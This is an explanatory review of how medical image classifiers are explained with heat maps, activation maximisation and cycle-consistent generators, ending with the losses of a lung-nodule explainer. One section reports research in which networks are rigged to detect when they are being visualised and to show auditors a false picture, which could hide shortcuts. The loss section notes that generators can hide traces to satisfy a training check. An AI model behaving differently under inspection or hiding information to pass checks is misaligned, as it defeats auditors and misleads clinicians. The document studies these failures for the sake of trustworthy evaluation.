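# Explaining medical image classifiers with activation maximisation and cycle-consistent generators, and how far clinicians can trust the explanations

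## What image classifiers do in the clinic and how generated images are used to explain them

A decision-support system in medical imaging is software that takes a patient's scan and gives the clinician a prediction, such as the probability that a growth is cancer. The clinician makes the decision. The prediction usually comes from a classifier, here a deep neural network that has learned from labelled images and whose numerical weights nobody can read as reasons. Katzmann, Taubmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explaining Clinical Decision Support Systems in Medical Imaging using Cycle-Consistent Activation Maximization* that clinicians often hesitate to adopt such systems for this reason. Researchers have responded with explainers, which are methods that give some account of why the classifier made its prediction. One family of explainers uses generated images. A second network redraws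 the patient's scan so that the classifier's prediction changes, and the clinician compares the two versions.

### A nodule scored 0.82

Suppose a CT scan shows a nodule, a small rounded spot in the lung. A classifier outputs 0.82 for "malignant", but the radiologist thinks the nodule is benign. She can justify her reading by pointing to the nodule's shape, margin and texture, while the classifier's score comes with no reasons she can check. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) describes some research classifiers that predict such attributes first and malignancy second, but an ordinary classifier computes the probability directly from the pixels.

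The network passes the pixel values through many layers of weighted sums and arrives at a score $S_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

With two classes, 0.82 means that the malignant score exceeds the benign score by about 1.5. Training only adjusted the weights until the correct class usually got the higher score on the labelled examples. Anything that separated the malignant scans from the benign ones in the training set can therefore raise the malignant score, whether it is a spiky margin or the look of images from the scanner at the hospital that supplied most of the cancers. The formula also does not guarantee that 82 of every 100 nodules with this output are malignant.

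A saliency map adds a location. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one by working out how strongly the class score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel of the image $I$:

$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}} \right|$$

A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether making that pixel lighter or darker would raise the nodule's malignancy score. Other heat-map methods do the calculation differently and some keep the sign, but according to Salahuddin and colleagues, the maps from all these methods mark the relevant regions without showing how those regions contribute. If the nodule's rim is bright on the map, the classifier may have responded to spikes in the margin, the density of the tissue, or a blood vessel touching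 the nodule, and the radiologist cannot tell which from the map.

Clinicians nevertheless mostly see heat maps. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Methods that attribute the prediction to parts of the input appeared in 37 studies, and images altered to flip the prediction appeared in five.

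### Generated images

Activation maximisation reverses the usual direction of training. The weights stay fixed, and the image changes until a chosen output of the network responds strongly. Simonyan and colleagues, who took the idea from work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009, looked for the image

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They started from a blank image and followed the gradient uphill. They maximised the raw score and not the probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, and they wanted to see the class in question. What comes out is a sort of portrait of the class as the network has learned it. It is a portrait of no patient in particular, and Katzmann and colleagues note that such images often have little realism.

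Generative adversarial networks (GANs) supply the realism. A GAN consists of a generator $G$, which makes images, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Training sets them against each other. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the simplest version as a zero-sum game, in which whatever lowers one network's cost raises the other's by the same amount. For a generator that starts from an existing image $x$ and should produce something like the real images $y$, the game is

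$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_y[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(G(x)))]$$

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, used this game to turn horses into zebras, and summer landscapes into winter ones, without a single matched pair of photographs. The game alone was not enough. A discriminator checks only whether the output looks like a zebra picture, so a generator could turn a given horse into any zebra in any field and still pass. Their system, CycleGAN, therefore has two generators, $G$ from collection $X$ to collection $Y$ and $F$ back again, each with its own discriminator, and a loss that penalises a round trip which fails to return to the starting image:

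$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1$$

They gave this cycle loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses. It forces $G$ to preserve enough of the original for $F$ to restore it, but $G$ can still make large changes to the image. Katzmann and colleagues, whose lung-nodule explainer builds on CycleGAN, therefore add a separate penalty on the difference between the original and the altered image.

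A counterfactual image is the patient's own scan with the smallest alteration that switches the classifier's prediction. If $C(x)$ is the malignancy output for scan $x$ and $d$ measures how far apart two images are, the counterfactual for the nodule above solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') < 0.5$$

Suppose the altered scan scores 0.30 and differs from the original in having a smooth nodule margin. Subtracting one image from the other gives a difference map that shows where the change is, and the altered scan shows what it is. The radiologist can then dispute a specific point, perhaps by replying that the spikes are scar tissue. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* recommends contrastive explanations for physicians largely for this reason. Knowing which values would have led to another result helps them reconstruct a line of reasoning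 and accept or reject it. This assumes that the alteration looks like something that occurs in a lung. Salahuddin and colleagues list unrealistic changes and limited resolution as the main weaknesses of the approach.

### Explaining the data and explaining the classifier

The original CycleGAN learns from two sets of images. Trained on benign and malignant nodules, it learns to redraw a malignant nodule as a benign one, often convincingly. The redrawn image reflects how the two sets differ, and no classifier is involved in producing it. Suppose two classifiers both give a nodule a score of 0.82, one because of the margin and the other because of the scanner's background noise. The CycleGAN draws the same picture in both cases, so that picture cannot explain both predictions.

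Knowing how diseased and healthy images differ can be very useful. Salahuddin and colleagues describe work by Narayanaswamy and colleagues, who applied CycleGAN to retinal images with and without diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. They ran the translation repeatedly to exaggerate the differences. A simple linear classifier using features from the regions they found this way performed about as well as deep networks. These differences are ones a network could have used to call a particular patient diseased, but the result doesn't show whether it used them.

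To explain a classifier, a generated image must depend on the classifier's output, which can be used either to train the generator or to guide a search after training. Katzmann and colleagues take the first approach. They train two generators on the same images without labels, and the generators differ because a loss term rewards one for raising the classifier's output and the other for lowering it. Cohen and colleagues take the second approach in a method for chest X-rays, which Salahuddin and colleagues also summarise. A network compresses the X-ray into a short code and can rebuild an image from any such code. The method shifts the patient's code in the direction that most increases the classifier's output, then rebuilds the image. The image network is trained without the classifier, but the classifier's gradient determines each shift of the code.

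Even when the classifier is used to train the generator, some of the generator's changes to an image may not affect the classifier's output. If the discriminator's real examples are all benign scans, the generator is rewarded for adding any feature typical of them, whether or not the classifier uses it. An altered image that flips the prediction therefore shows that the changes are sufficient together, but not which of them were responsible.

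### Faithful, plausible and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field two terms for this problem, "faithful" and "plausible". An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but the terms are now used in medicine too. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for example, relies on them for predictions about dementia.

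A heat map of the lung scan highlights the nodule's spiky margin, which the radiologist finds plausible because spiky margins suggest cancer. But the heat map is unfaithful, because the classifier's output depends far more on a faint ring near the edge of the image, an artefact of one hospital's scanner. Smoothing the margin lowers the output only from 0.82 to 0.80, while erasing the ring lowers it to 0.25. The ring is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

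The numbers in that example are invented, but the gap it illustrates also occurs in practice. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared heat-map methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they illustrate, every method designed to explain a specific class marked the lesion. They then removed patches from the test images in the order each method ranked them and measured how the classifier's confidence fell. On their summary measure, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the weakest of the others about 0.45, against 0.512 for patches removed at random. Maps that all mark the tumour can therefore differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the classifier. The exact ranking of the methods is less reliable, because the classifier was mediocre (57% accuracy over three classes) and the ranking changed with the way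 patches were removed.

A heat map can also look wrong and still be accurate. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) imagine one that highlights patient information printed in the background of the image. Such a map looks absurd next to one that outlines a tumour, but it may show exactly what a flawed classifier does. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* criticises heat maps as prone to highlighting surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts, but this is a fault in the map only if the classifier ignores those features. If the classifier relies on them, the map is accurate and the classifier is at fault.

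Usefulness is a third property, which Lago and colleagues define as whether the clinician performs better or faster with the explanation than without it. Only a study with clinicians can measure this. A useful explanation may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explainer for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. An imaging explainer that drew crisp changes for correct predictions and smudges for wrong ones would also be useful without being faithful.

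Asking radiologists whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested separately, for example by removing patches, as described above, or by using classifiers with a planted shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a deep network is faithful in every case, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

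### Who uses an explanation

A developer wants to find out what is wrong with the classifier and fix it, perhaps by collecting different training scans. For this purpose, an explanation's faithfulness to the classifier matters most. A crude altered image in which a chest tube disappears and the prediction flips is more useful than a polished one in which the lung clears. But a single image is rarely enough. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which look for patterns across a whole dataset. They consider global explanations advantageous during development, for checking whether the model has picked up a bias.

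An auditor at a regulator or in a hospital's safety team has to judge a classifier they did not build. They need explanations whose faithfulness has been measured over many patients. They also need what Lago and colleagues call consistency, which means that a slight rotation or a lower X-ray dose should not change the explanation. Their framework checks consistency first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and only methods that pass go on to clinicians. An explainer that faithfully exposes a shortcut scores badly on plausibility, so applying this order strictly could eliminate it before anybody tests its faithfulness. However, Lago and colleagues say that plausibility and faithfulness need independent evaluation, and they set no pass mark for either.

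Patients can rarely judge whether the lung in a generated image is anatomically plausible. They need an explanation in plain language, usually from their doctor, and they rely on other people to have checked that it is true. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026) distinguish the explanation a method produces from the meaning a person gives it, and patients need help mainly with the second.

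Some outputs need no explanation. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* gives the example of segmentation, where the software outlines a structure and the physician can see whether the outline is right. Physicians can't check a diagnosis or a prognosis this way. The radiologist with the 0.82 has one patient and little time, and she needs help deciding whether to overrule the classifier. An explanation therefore has to be useful to her, above all when the classifier is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg, discussing a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". A radiologist faces the same risk if she drops a correct objection because the heat map highlighted the nodule. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 studies measured trust explicitly, and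 24 of them found that explanations raised it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

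## Activation maximisation on brain scans and other medical images

Activation maximisation produces an image that depends only on the network, not on any patient's scan (Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter, 2022, *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*). It cannot explain why one nodule scored 0.82, so it is more useful to developers and auditors than to clinicians. Its problems still matter to clinicians because the generators that redraw a patient's scan also work by driving a network's output up or down.

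### The search

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare the method with an experiment from the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. Researchers can do much the same with an artificial network by running thousands of existing pictures through it and keeping those that activate a unit most. But if one of these shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Activation maximisation builds a picture from scratch instead. In its general form, the problem is

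$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a(x) - R(x) \big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The unit can be the output for "malignant", a single neuron deep inside the network, or a whole channel, meaning all the neurons that apply one filter at different positions.

The search starts from an image of random noise. The network processes it and produces an activation. Backpropagation, which during training computes how to adjust the weights, now computes how the activation would change with each pixel. Every pixel then takes a small step that raises the activation and lowers the penalty:

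$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The new image goes through the network, and the loop continues until the activation reaches a chosen level or the maximum number of steps is complete. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that 2,000 steps were enough for classifiers of everyday photographs.

The image produced for a class can depend on which quantity the search maximises. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that raising the raw score for a hartebeest tends to raise the score for an impala, another antelope, so the image may show features the two animals share. Maximising the logarithm of the softmax probability avoids this because it also rewards lowering the other scores. The same problem could arise in a medical classifier with the outputs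 "benign" and "malignant", since any nodule-like shape might raise both scores.

### Noise, penalties and learned priors

Without the penalty, the search usually ends in something that looks like static. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the class "bell pepper". The network classifies it as a bell pepper, and no person would. The cause is the number of pixels. If every pixel value shifts by a tiny amount $\delta$ in its favourable direction, the activation rises by roughly

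$$\delta \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values to sum over. Many minute, uncoordinated changes can add up to a large effect, and nothing in the objective rewards neighbouring pixels for forming an edge or a surface. A search that starts from a real photograph has the same problem. It can turn a school bus into an "ostrich" for the network while the picture still shows a bus. The problem has not gone away with newer work: *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that naive optimisation often produces high-frequency artefacts similar to those in adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network.

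The network does respond to the static, but no scanner would produce such an image and no person can interpret it. Researchers therefore add penalties or other constraints, known as image priors, that encode what natural images look like.

The penalty on squared pixel values that Simonyan and colleagues used still allows speckle. A total variation penalty, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, penalises speckle heavily and smooth areas with a few edges only lightly. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Jitter shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, so patterns that still excite the unit after small shifts build up more than those that need one exact alignment.

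All these priors act locally. The bell pepper image now contains recognisable pieces of pepper, but they are scattered across the frame because another patch of shiny green skin raises the score wherever it appears. Some researchers start from the average training image or concentrate the changes near the centre, which helps a little. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned the whole pepper or only its skin, and a prior that forces the pieces into one pepper would make it harder to tell.

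A generator trained as part of a GAN is a much stronger prior. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator $G$ learns to rebuild a photograph from a code of 4,096 numbers, which a classifier computes for that photograph in one of its late layers. The search then changes the code $h$ and no longer the pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( a(G(h)) - R(h) \big)$$

The gradient passes back through the classifier and then the generator, so one step changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. The resulting images have natural colours and coherent objects but lack variety. A later version addresses this with a learned prior on the codes and random noise at every step.

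The survey also puts these methods into one probabilistic formula. Each step adds three terms to the image:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The first term comes from the classifier and makes class $y$ more probable. The second comes from the prior and makes the image more typical of images in general. The third is noise. Setting $\epsilon_2$ to zero produces an image that looks like static. Raising it produces a better-looking image, but more of that image comes from the prior, and you can't tell from the finished image which details came from which term.

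Activation maximisation has exposed faults in networks trained on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still included one. Carloni found fingers and hands in the images for "hammer" and "screw", and wire fencing in the image for "llama", presumably because many of the training photographs came from zoos. He could recognise these features as shortcuts because everybody knows what hammers, screws and llamas look like.

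### Brain tumours, planted lesions and chest X-rays

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied activation maximisation to three networks that outline brain tumours on MRI. At first the filters yielded only repeating noise. Adding jitter, small rotations, total variation and a term that pulled the image towards the average training scan produced distinct shapes and textures, though these were harder to interpret than the equivalents for photographs. A stronger pull towards the average scan made the images more elliptical, like a brain, but that outline came from the template and is not evidence of what the filter detects. Natekar and colleagues doubted whether the shapes faithfully reflected what the filters detect, and left evaluation by radiologists to future work. They got clearer results from real scans when they marked where each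 filter responded most, compared the marked region with expert outlines, and found that one filter picked out the whole tumour.

Nobody knew in advance what those tumour filters should look like. Eitel and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial lesions whose shapes they knew. They took 136,080 slices from MRI scans of 1,854 mostly healthy people and added either a soft round blob or a sharp-edged square to about half of them. Small networks learned to detect each kind of lesion with over 99% balanced accuracy. Images generated from the first layers showed mostly wavy stripes, much as in networks for photographs. By the third layer, the method had recovered the lesion shapes, with rectangles filling the images from the square-lesion network and a honeycomb-like pattern in one image from the round-lesion network.

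A third network classified the same people's scans by sex with 92% balanced accuracy, but its images remained blurry and ambiguous, possibly because sex differences in the brain have no single outline. The network was also trained on only about 1,200 three-dimensional scans, compared with 81,135 slices for each lesion network, and Eitel and colleagues suspect that it needed more data. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Some regularisers also degraded the images. Rotating or shifting the image during the search produced artefacts at its borders, and one smoothing filter removed too much detail.

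The outcome was similar with a real disease. In *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sagar (2020) trained networks to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In the network he examined most closely, which reached 74% accuracy, deeper layers gave more complex patterns, but he could not recognise any of them. He took the complexity as a sign that the network had learned something useful, but this is weak evidence because a network that had learned a shortcut could also produce complex patterns.

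Carloni asked whether activation maximisation works for medical imaging. He took a standard network already trained to classify photographs and adapted it to a public collection of chest X-rays. One task was to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the other was to tell male from female patients. For each task, he trained one version by adjusting only the last layer and another by retraining the whole network.

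| Task | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or no finding | 66.76% | 68.98% |
| Male or female | 79.79% | 95.81% |

Retraining raised accuracy on both tasks, but the images became more abstract and harder to interpret. He had hoped they would show how the network recognised a patient's sex, which could matter for privacy, but he could not tell even when the network was almost 96% accurate. The images also changed greatly with the search settings, whereas those for photographs had stayed broadly stable.

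He based this verdict on his own inspection of images from one architecture. His heading, "Accuracy Rises, Interpretability Falls", also suggests a closer link than the results support, because accuracy rose by only two points in the first task. With only its last layer retrained, the network still used features learned from photographs, which may have made its images look more familiar. They would then have been easier to read without revealing any more about chest X-rays.

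He also tried priors made for chest X-rays, which rewarded left-right symmetry, the usual distribution of grey values, the grainy noise of radiography and the frequency spectrum of an average X-ray. He could not find a balance between them that made the images clearer. The symmetry prior also works against any one-sided finding, such as pneumonia in one lung.

Other researchers apply the method to small pieces of an image. *Automatic localization and segmentation of focal cortical dysplasia in FLAIR‐negative patients*, which concerns a malformation of the brain's cortex, uses it to produce pattern blocks for a network whose input is only 28 × 28 pixels. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) works with patches of microscope slides. Alongside ordinary class images it builds an atlas. It records the activations that training patches produce at some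 layer $l$ and then searches, for each cell of the atlas, for an image whose activation $f_l(x)$ matches a target $f^*$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \mathcal{L}\big(f_l(x), f^*\big)$$

This search has a target based on real tissue, while plain maximisation can push a unit's activation far above the level any real slide would produce. Small patches may suit the method better than whole organs, because a repeating texture does not need to form a coherent lung or brain.

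### Why disease suits the method less well

Chest X-rays look more alike than photographs of an everyday object, which vary in angle, background and lighting. Carloni averaged more than 86,000 chest X-rays and still got a clear chest, with the spine in the middle and a dark lung on either side. A classifier therefore has to rely on small differences between the images. Aeroplanes and cats have shapes that anyone can recognise, but the features that separate pneumonia from fluid in the lungs are much subtler. X-rays are also grey, so they lack the colour that helps a viewer recognise a lemon.

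Some diseases look more distinctive on a brain scan than others. Eitel and colleagues mention progressive supranuclear palsy, in which the shrunken midbrain resembles a hummingbird in profile. Most targets of brain classifiers have no such recognisable shape. Alzheimer's disease, for example, shrinks tissue, and the shrinkage is visible only by comparison with the rest of the brain or with what is normal for the patient's age. It is not obvious how a search that rewards local patterns could depict missing tissue.

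The output labels make this worse, because the "finding" output in the chest X-ray experiment had to cover every abnormality in the collection, from an enlarged heart to pneumonia. Nguyen and colleagues note that a unit can respond to several different things, but that searches from different random starts often converge on similar images. A single image for "finding" might therefore show one abnormality, or a blend that no patient has. It is even harder to say what an image for "no finding" should show, since that label means the absence of disease.

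### Networks with misleading visualisations

All this could leave the impression that medical visualisations are merely hard to read. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether even clear ones can be trusted. They began by building networks to deceive. In a standard photograph classifier they took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They added a detector $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during activation maximisation. With a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

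$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero and the new unit $A$ behaves exactly like the feather unit. During activation maximisation, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and the search produces an image of a doughnut. The detector can easily distinguish the two cases, because the search starts from noise and its images never look like photographs along the way. It was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues rewired the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make activation maximisation produce an image of the Mona Lisa for the rewired units.

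Geirhos and colleagues also used a trick that needed no detector. Activation maximisation drives units far beyond the levels that photographs reach, so they added units with a threshold above anything natural images trigger. These added units are inactive in ordinary use but determine the picture that activation maximisation produces. With them in place, all 512 units of one layer produced nearly identical pictures, and accuracy did not change. In principle, a company could use such tricks to hide a shortcut from an auditor who relies on visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether that will ever be realistic, and offer it mainly as proof that a unit's picture may not reflect its behaviour.

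They then examined an ordinary network that nobody had tampered with. If the image for "cat" really explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. At every layer they measured the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations of two images and put the result on a common scale:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{visualisation, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{photos, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}$$

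A value of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The cat image therefore activated the cat output, but the network processed it largely differently from photographs of cats.

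This is the more worrying result for honest users, though it comes from one network, one visualisation method and photographs. The mismatch covered the early layers, which process edges and textures and where differences would be tolerable, but also middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. None of the medical studies above included this check. Its results would be harder to interpret for medical images, because chest X-rays with and without disease already activate much the same units, which leaves little room between 0 and 1.

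Better optimisation cannot remove the problem entirely. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for a viewer who gets the images with the highest and lowest activation, and both values, and wants to predict the activation $f(x)$ for a new image. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the range. For any method of prediction $P$ and any network function $f$, there is another network function $f'$ with exactly the same extremes $\Phi$ for which

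$$\lVert f' - P(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \geq \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

so nobody can guarantee a better result than the midpoint guess. Two malignancy classifiers could have the same spiky nodule as their highest-scoring image. One might give high scores to all spiky nodules, and the other to that image alone. The theorem holds even for networks trained in the usual way to minimise error on a dataset, and a companion result extends it to the easier question of whether a new image scores nearer the top or the bottom. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions or with strong prior knowledge, for instance that the output changes slowly as the image changes. The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that a typical visualisation misleads. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly recommend the method for exploring and not for confirming, always with real examples alongside.

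In the main reply to this criticism, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) accepts much of it and attributes the weaknesses partly to unrealistic images and partly to using visualisations on their own. It produces images that are closer to natural ones by its own measures, and recommends them as a supplement to other explanations. *VITAL* (2025) also aims for more understandable visualisations, by aligning distributions and following the relevant flow of information. *Probing the Probes* uses generated images as a supplement, comparing them with real images that represent the same concept and finding the two consistent. None of these approaches avoids the theorem, which applies whether or not the images are realistic.

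### When a learned generator does the drawing

A powerful prior makes the images more realistic, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it also makes it unclear whether a feature comes from the prior, the network or both. They tested their own generator by training a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels. The generated images had the swapped colours, although the generator had learned from normal photographs, so a learned prior does not always override the classifier. But swapped colours affect every pixel of every training image, so they are about the easiest peculiarity to detect.

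A medical shortcut can be much fainter, such as the ring that one hospital's scanner leaves near the edge of the image. Suppose a classifier relies on that ring, but the generator has learned to draw clean lungs. The search can return only what the generator can draw, so it will return something else that raises the score a little, perhaps a spiky nodule. The viewer will see a convincing cancer where there should be a ring. The generator can also add features that the classifier ignores. If spiky nodules in the training scans usually came with emphysema, the generator may draw the two together, and the viewer will wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to both.

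Katzmann and colleagues use activation maximisation as a training loss for generators that start from the patient's own scan. The viewer can then compare the generated image with the original, but both errors remain possible. Judging such systems by how realistic their images look would not reveal either error. *Sparks of Explainability* argues for realism but acknowledges that a visualisation may have to depart from natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and would then score worse on the paper's own measures.

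## A cycle-consistent explainer for lung nodules and breast ultrasound

Katzmann and colleagues wanted an explainer that works with the few hundred images a hospital may have for one task. Earlier GAN-based explainers had learned from 60,000 to 220,000 images, while theirs had 537 lung nodules for training and validation. Their explainer redraws each nodule twice, once to raise the classifier's malignancy output and once to lower it, and combines the two results into a coloured map laid over the original scan.

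### Two generators and one pool of scans

The raising generator $G^+$ and the lowering generator $G^-$ learn from the same unlabelled pool of benign and malignant nodules, while the weights of the classifier $C$ stay fixed. Each generator has its own discriminator, but both discriminators compare the redrawn nodules with random members of this pool. The generators' training therefore differs only in whether they must raise or lower the classifier's output. Sharing the pool makes the redrawn images more likely to reflect the classifier, because neither generator is rewarded just for adding features typical of benign scans.

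About 45% of the nodules in the mixed pool are malignant, but if $G^+$ succeeded completely, nearly all its images would look malignant. Its discriminator could treat that look as a clue that an image is generated. Training $G^+$ to make realistic images would then conflict with training it to raise the output. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Oncology*, Katzmann (2022) calls the method a black-box explainer because it works with any network architecture. But it needs access to the classifier's weights, because training sends a gradient back through the classifier to the generator. A hospital whose software returns only a probability could not use it.

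### The four losses

Each generator minimises the sum of four losses. Two of them rely on a measure called structural similarity, which compares small patches of two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{DSSIM}(x,y) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} S(x,y)$$

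The constants $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat patches. Identical images have a similarity of 1 and a loss of 0.5. This constant offset from 0 does not affect training because its gradient is zero.

**Cycle loss.** This version of the round-trip penalty combines the pixel difference with structural dissimilarity. With $x'$ as the image after the round trip, the loss is

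$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}(x, x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x - x'| + \mathcal{L}_{DSSIM}(x, x')\big)$$

Without a constraint, a generator could draw the same convincing malignant nodule for every patient, a failure known as mode collapse. Katzmann says GANs are prone to this when they have little training data, and he chose a cycle-consistent design because the two generators constrain each other.

Using one pool creates a conflict that the original CycleGAN does not have. If a nodule already scores 0.90, the raising generator barely changes it, and the new version scores perhaps 0.95. To complete the cycle, the lowering generator must turn this version back into the original at 0.90. But when it receives the original directly, it must bring the score down towards zero. It therefore has to change one image slightly and an almost identical one substantially. Training can produce a compromise between the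 losses, or the lowering generator can learn to detect a faint trace left by the raising generator. Cycle-consistent generators are known to hide information in this way.

A separate similarity loss, $\mathcal{L}_{sim} = \mathcal{L}_{DSSIM}(x, G^+(x))$, penalises differences between the original and the redrawn nodule. For the lowering generator, $G^-$ replaces $G^+$. Without this loss, a generator could redraw every blood vessel around the nodule, as long as the other generator could undo the change.

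Structural similarity changes little when brightness changes uniformly, so Katzmann and colleagues added the term $|x - x'|$ to the cycle loss, but they left it out of the similarity loss. If a patch brightens evenly from 0.5 to 0.6, its structural dissimilarity rises by only about 0.008, so the generators can change a nodule's brightness with almost no penalty from this loss. For the lung scans, the finished map shows differences in brightness, which are the changes the similarity loss restrains least.

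**Discriminator loss.** Without the discriminators, the generators could change the classifier's output by adding invisible noise, as activation maximisation can without a prior. Each discriminator receives a real nodule and a redrawn one in random order and predicts which is real. It makes a separate prediction for each of many overlapping patches, so a single artefact at the border cannot determine the result for the whole image. Showing the images in pairs also gives steadier feedback in regions that vary a lot between patients. The generator's loss is low when the discriminator's predictions are wrong.

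**Activation loss.** This loss connects the generators to the classifier. For the raising and the lowering generator respectively, it is

$$-\log C(G^+(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\big(1 - C(G^-(x))\big)$$

If the lowering generator leaves a nodule's score at 0.82, its activation loss is 1.71. Lowering the score to 0.30 reduces the loss to 0.36. Without this loss, returning every scan unchanged would minimise the remaining losses for both generators, because the round trip would reproduce the scan exactly, the output would match the input, and the discriminators would have nothing to detect.

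The complete loss for the raising generator, with $x_a$ as the scan to redraw and $x_b$ as a random real scan for the discriminator, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{G^+} = \mathcal{L}_{cyc}\big(x_a, G^-(G^+(x_a))\big) + \mathcal{L}_{sim}\big(x_a, G^+(x_a)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(G^+(x_a), x_b\big) - \log C\big(G^+(x_a)\big)$$

The published equation differs in its last term, which applies the activation loss to $C(x_a)$, the classifier's output for the unmodified scan. That output does not depend on the generator, so the term's gradient with respect to the generator's weights is zero. Anyone who implemented the equation as written would end up with two generators that change nothing, and so with blank maps. This must be a misprint, because the generators did shift the classifier's output, and the thesis states that the loss uses the classifier's estimate for the modified sample, although its equation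 repeats the error.

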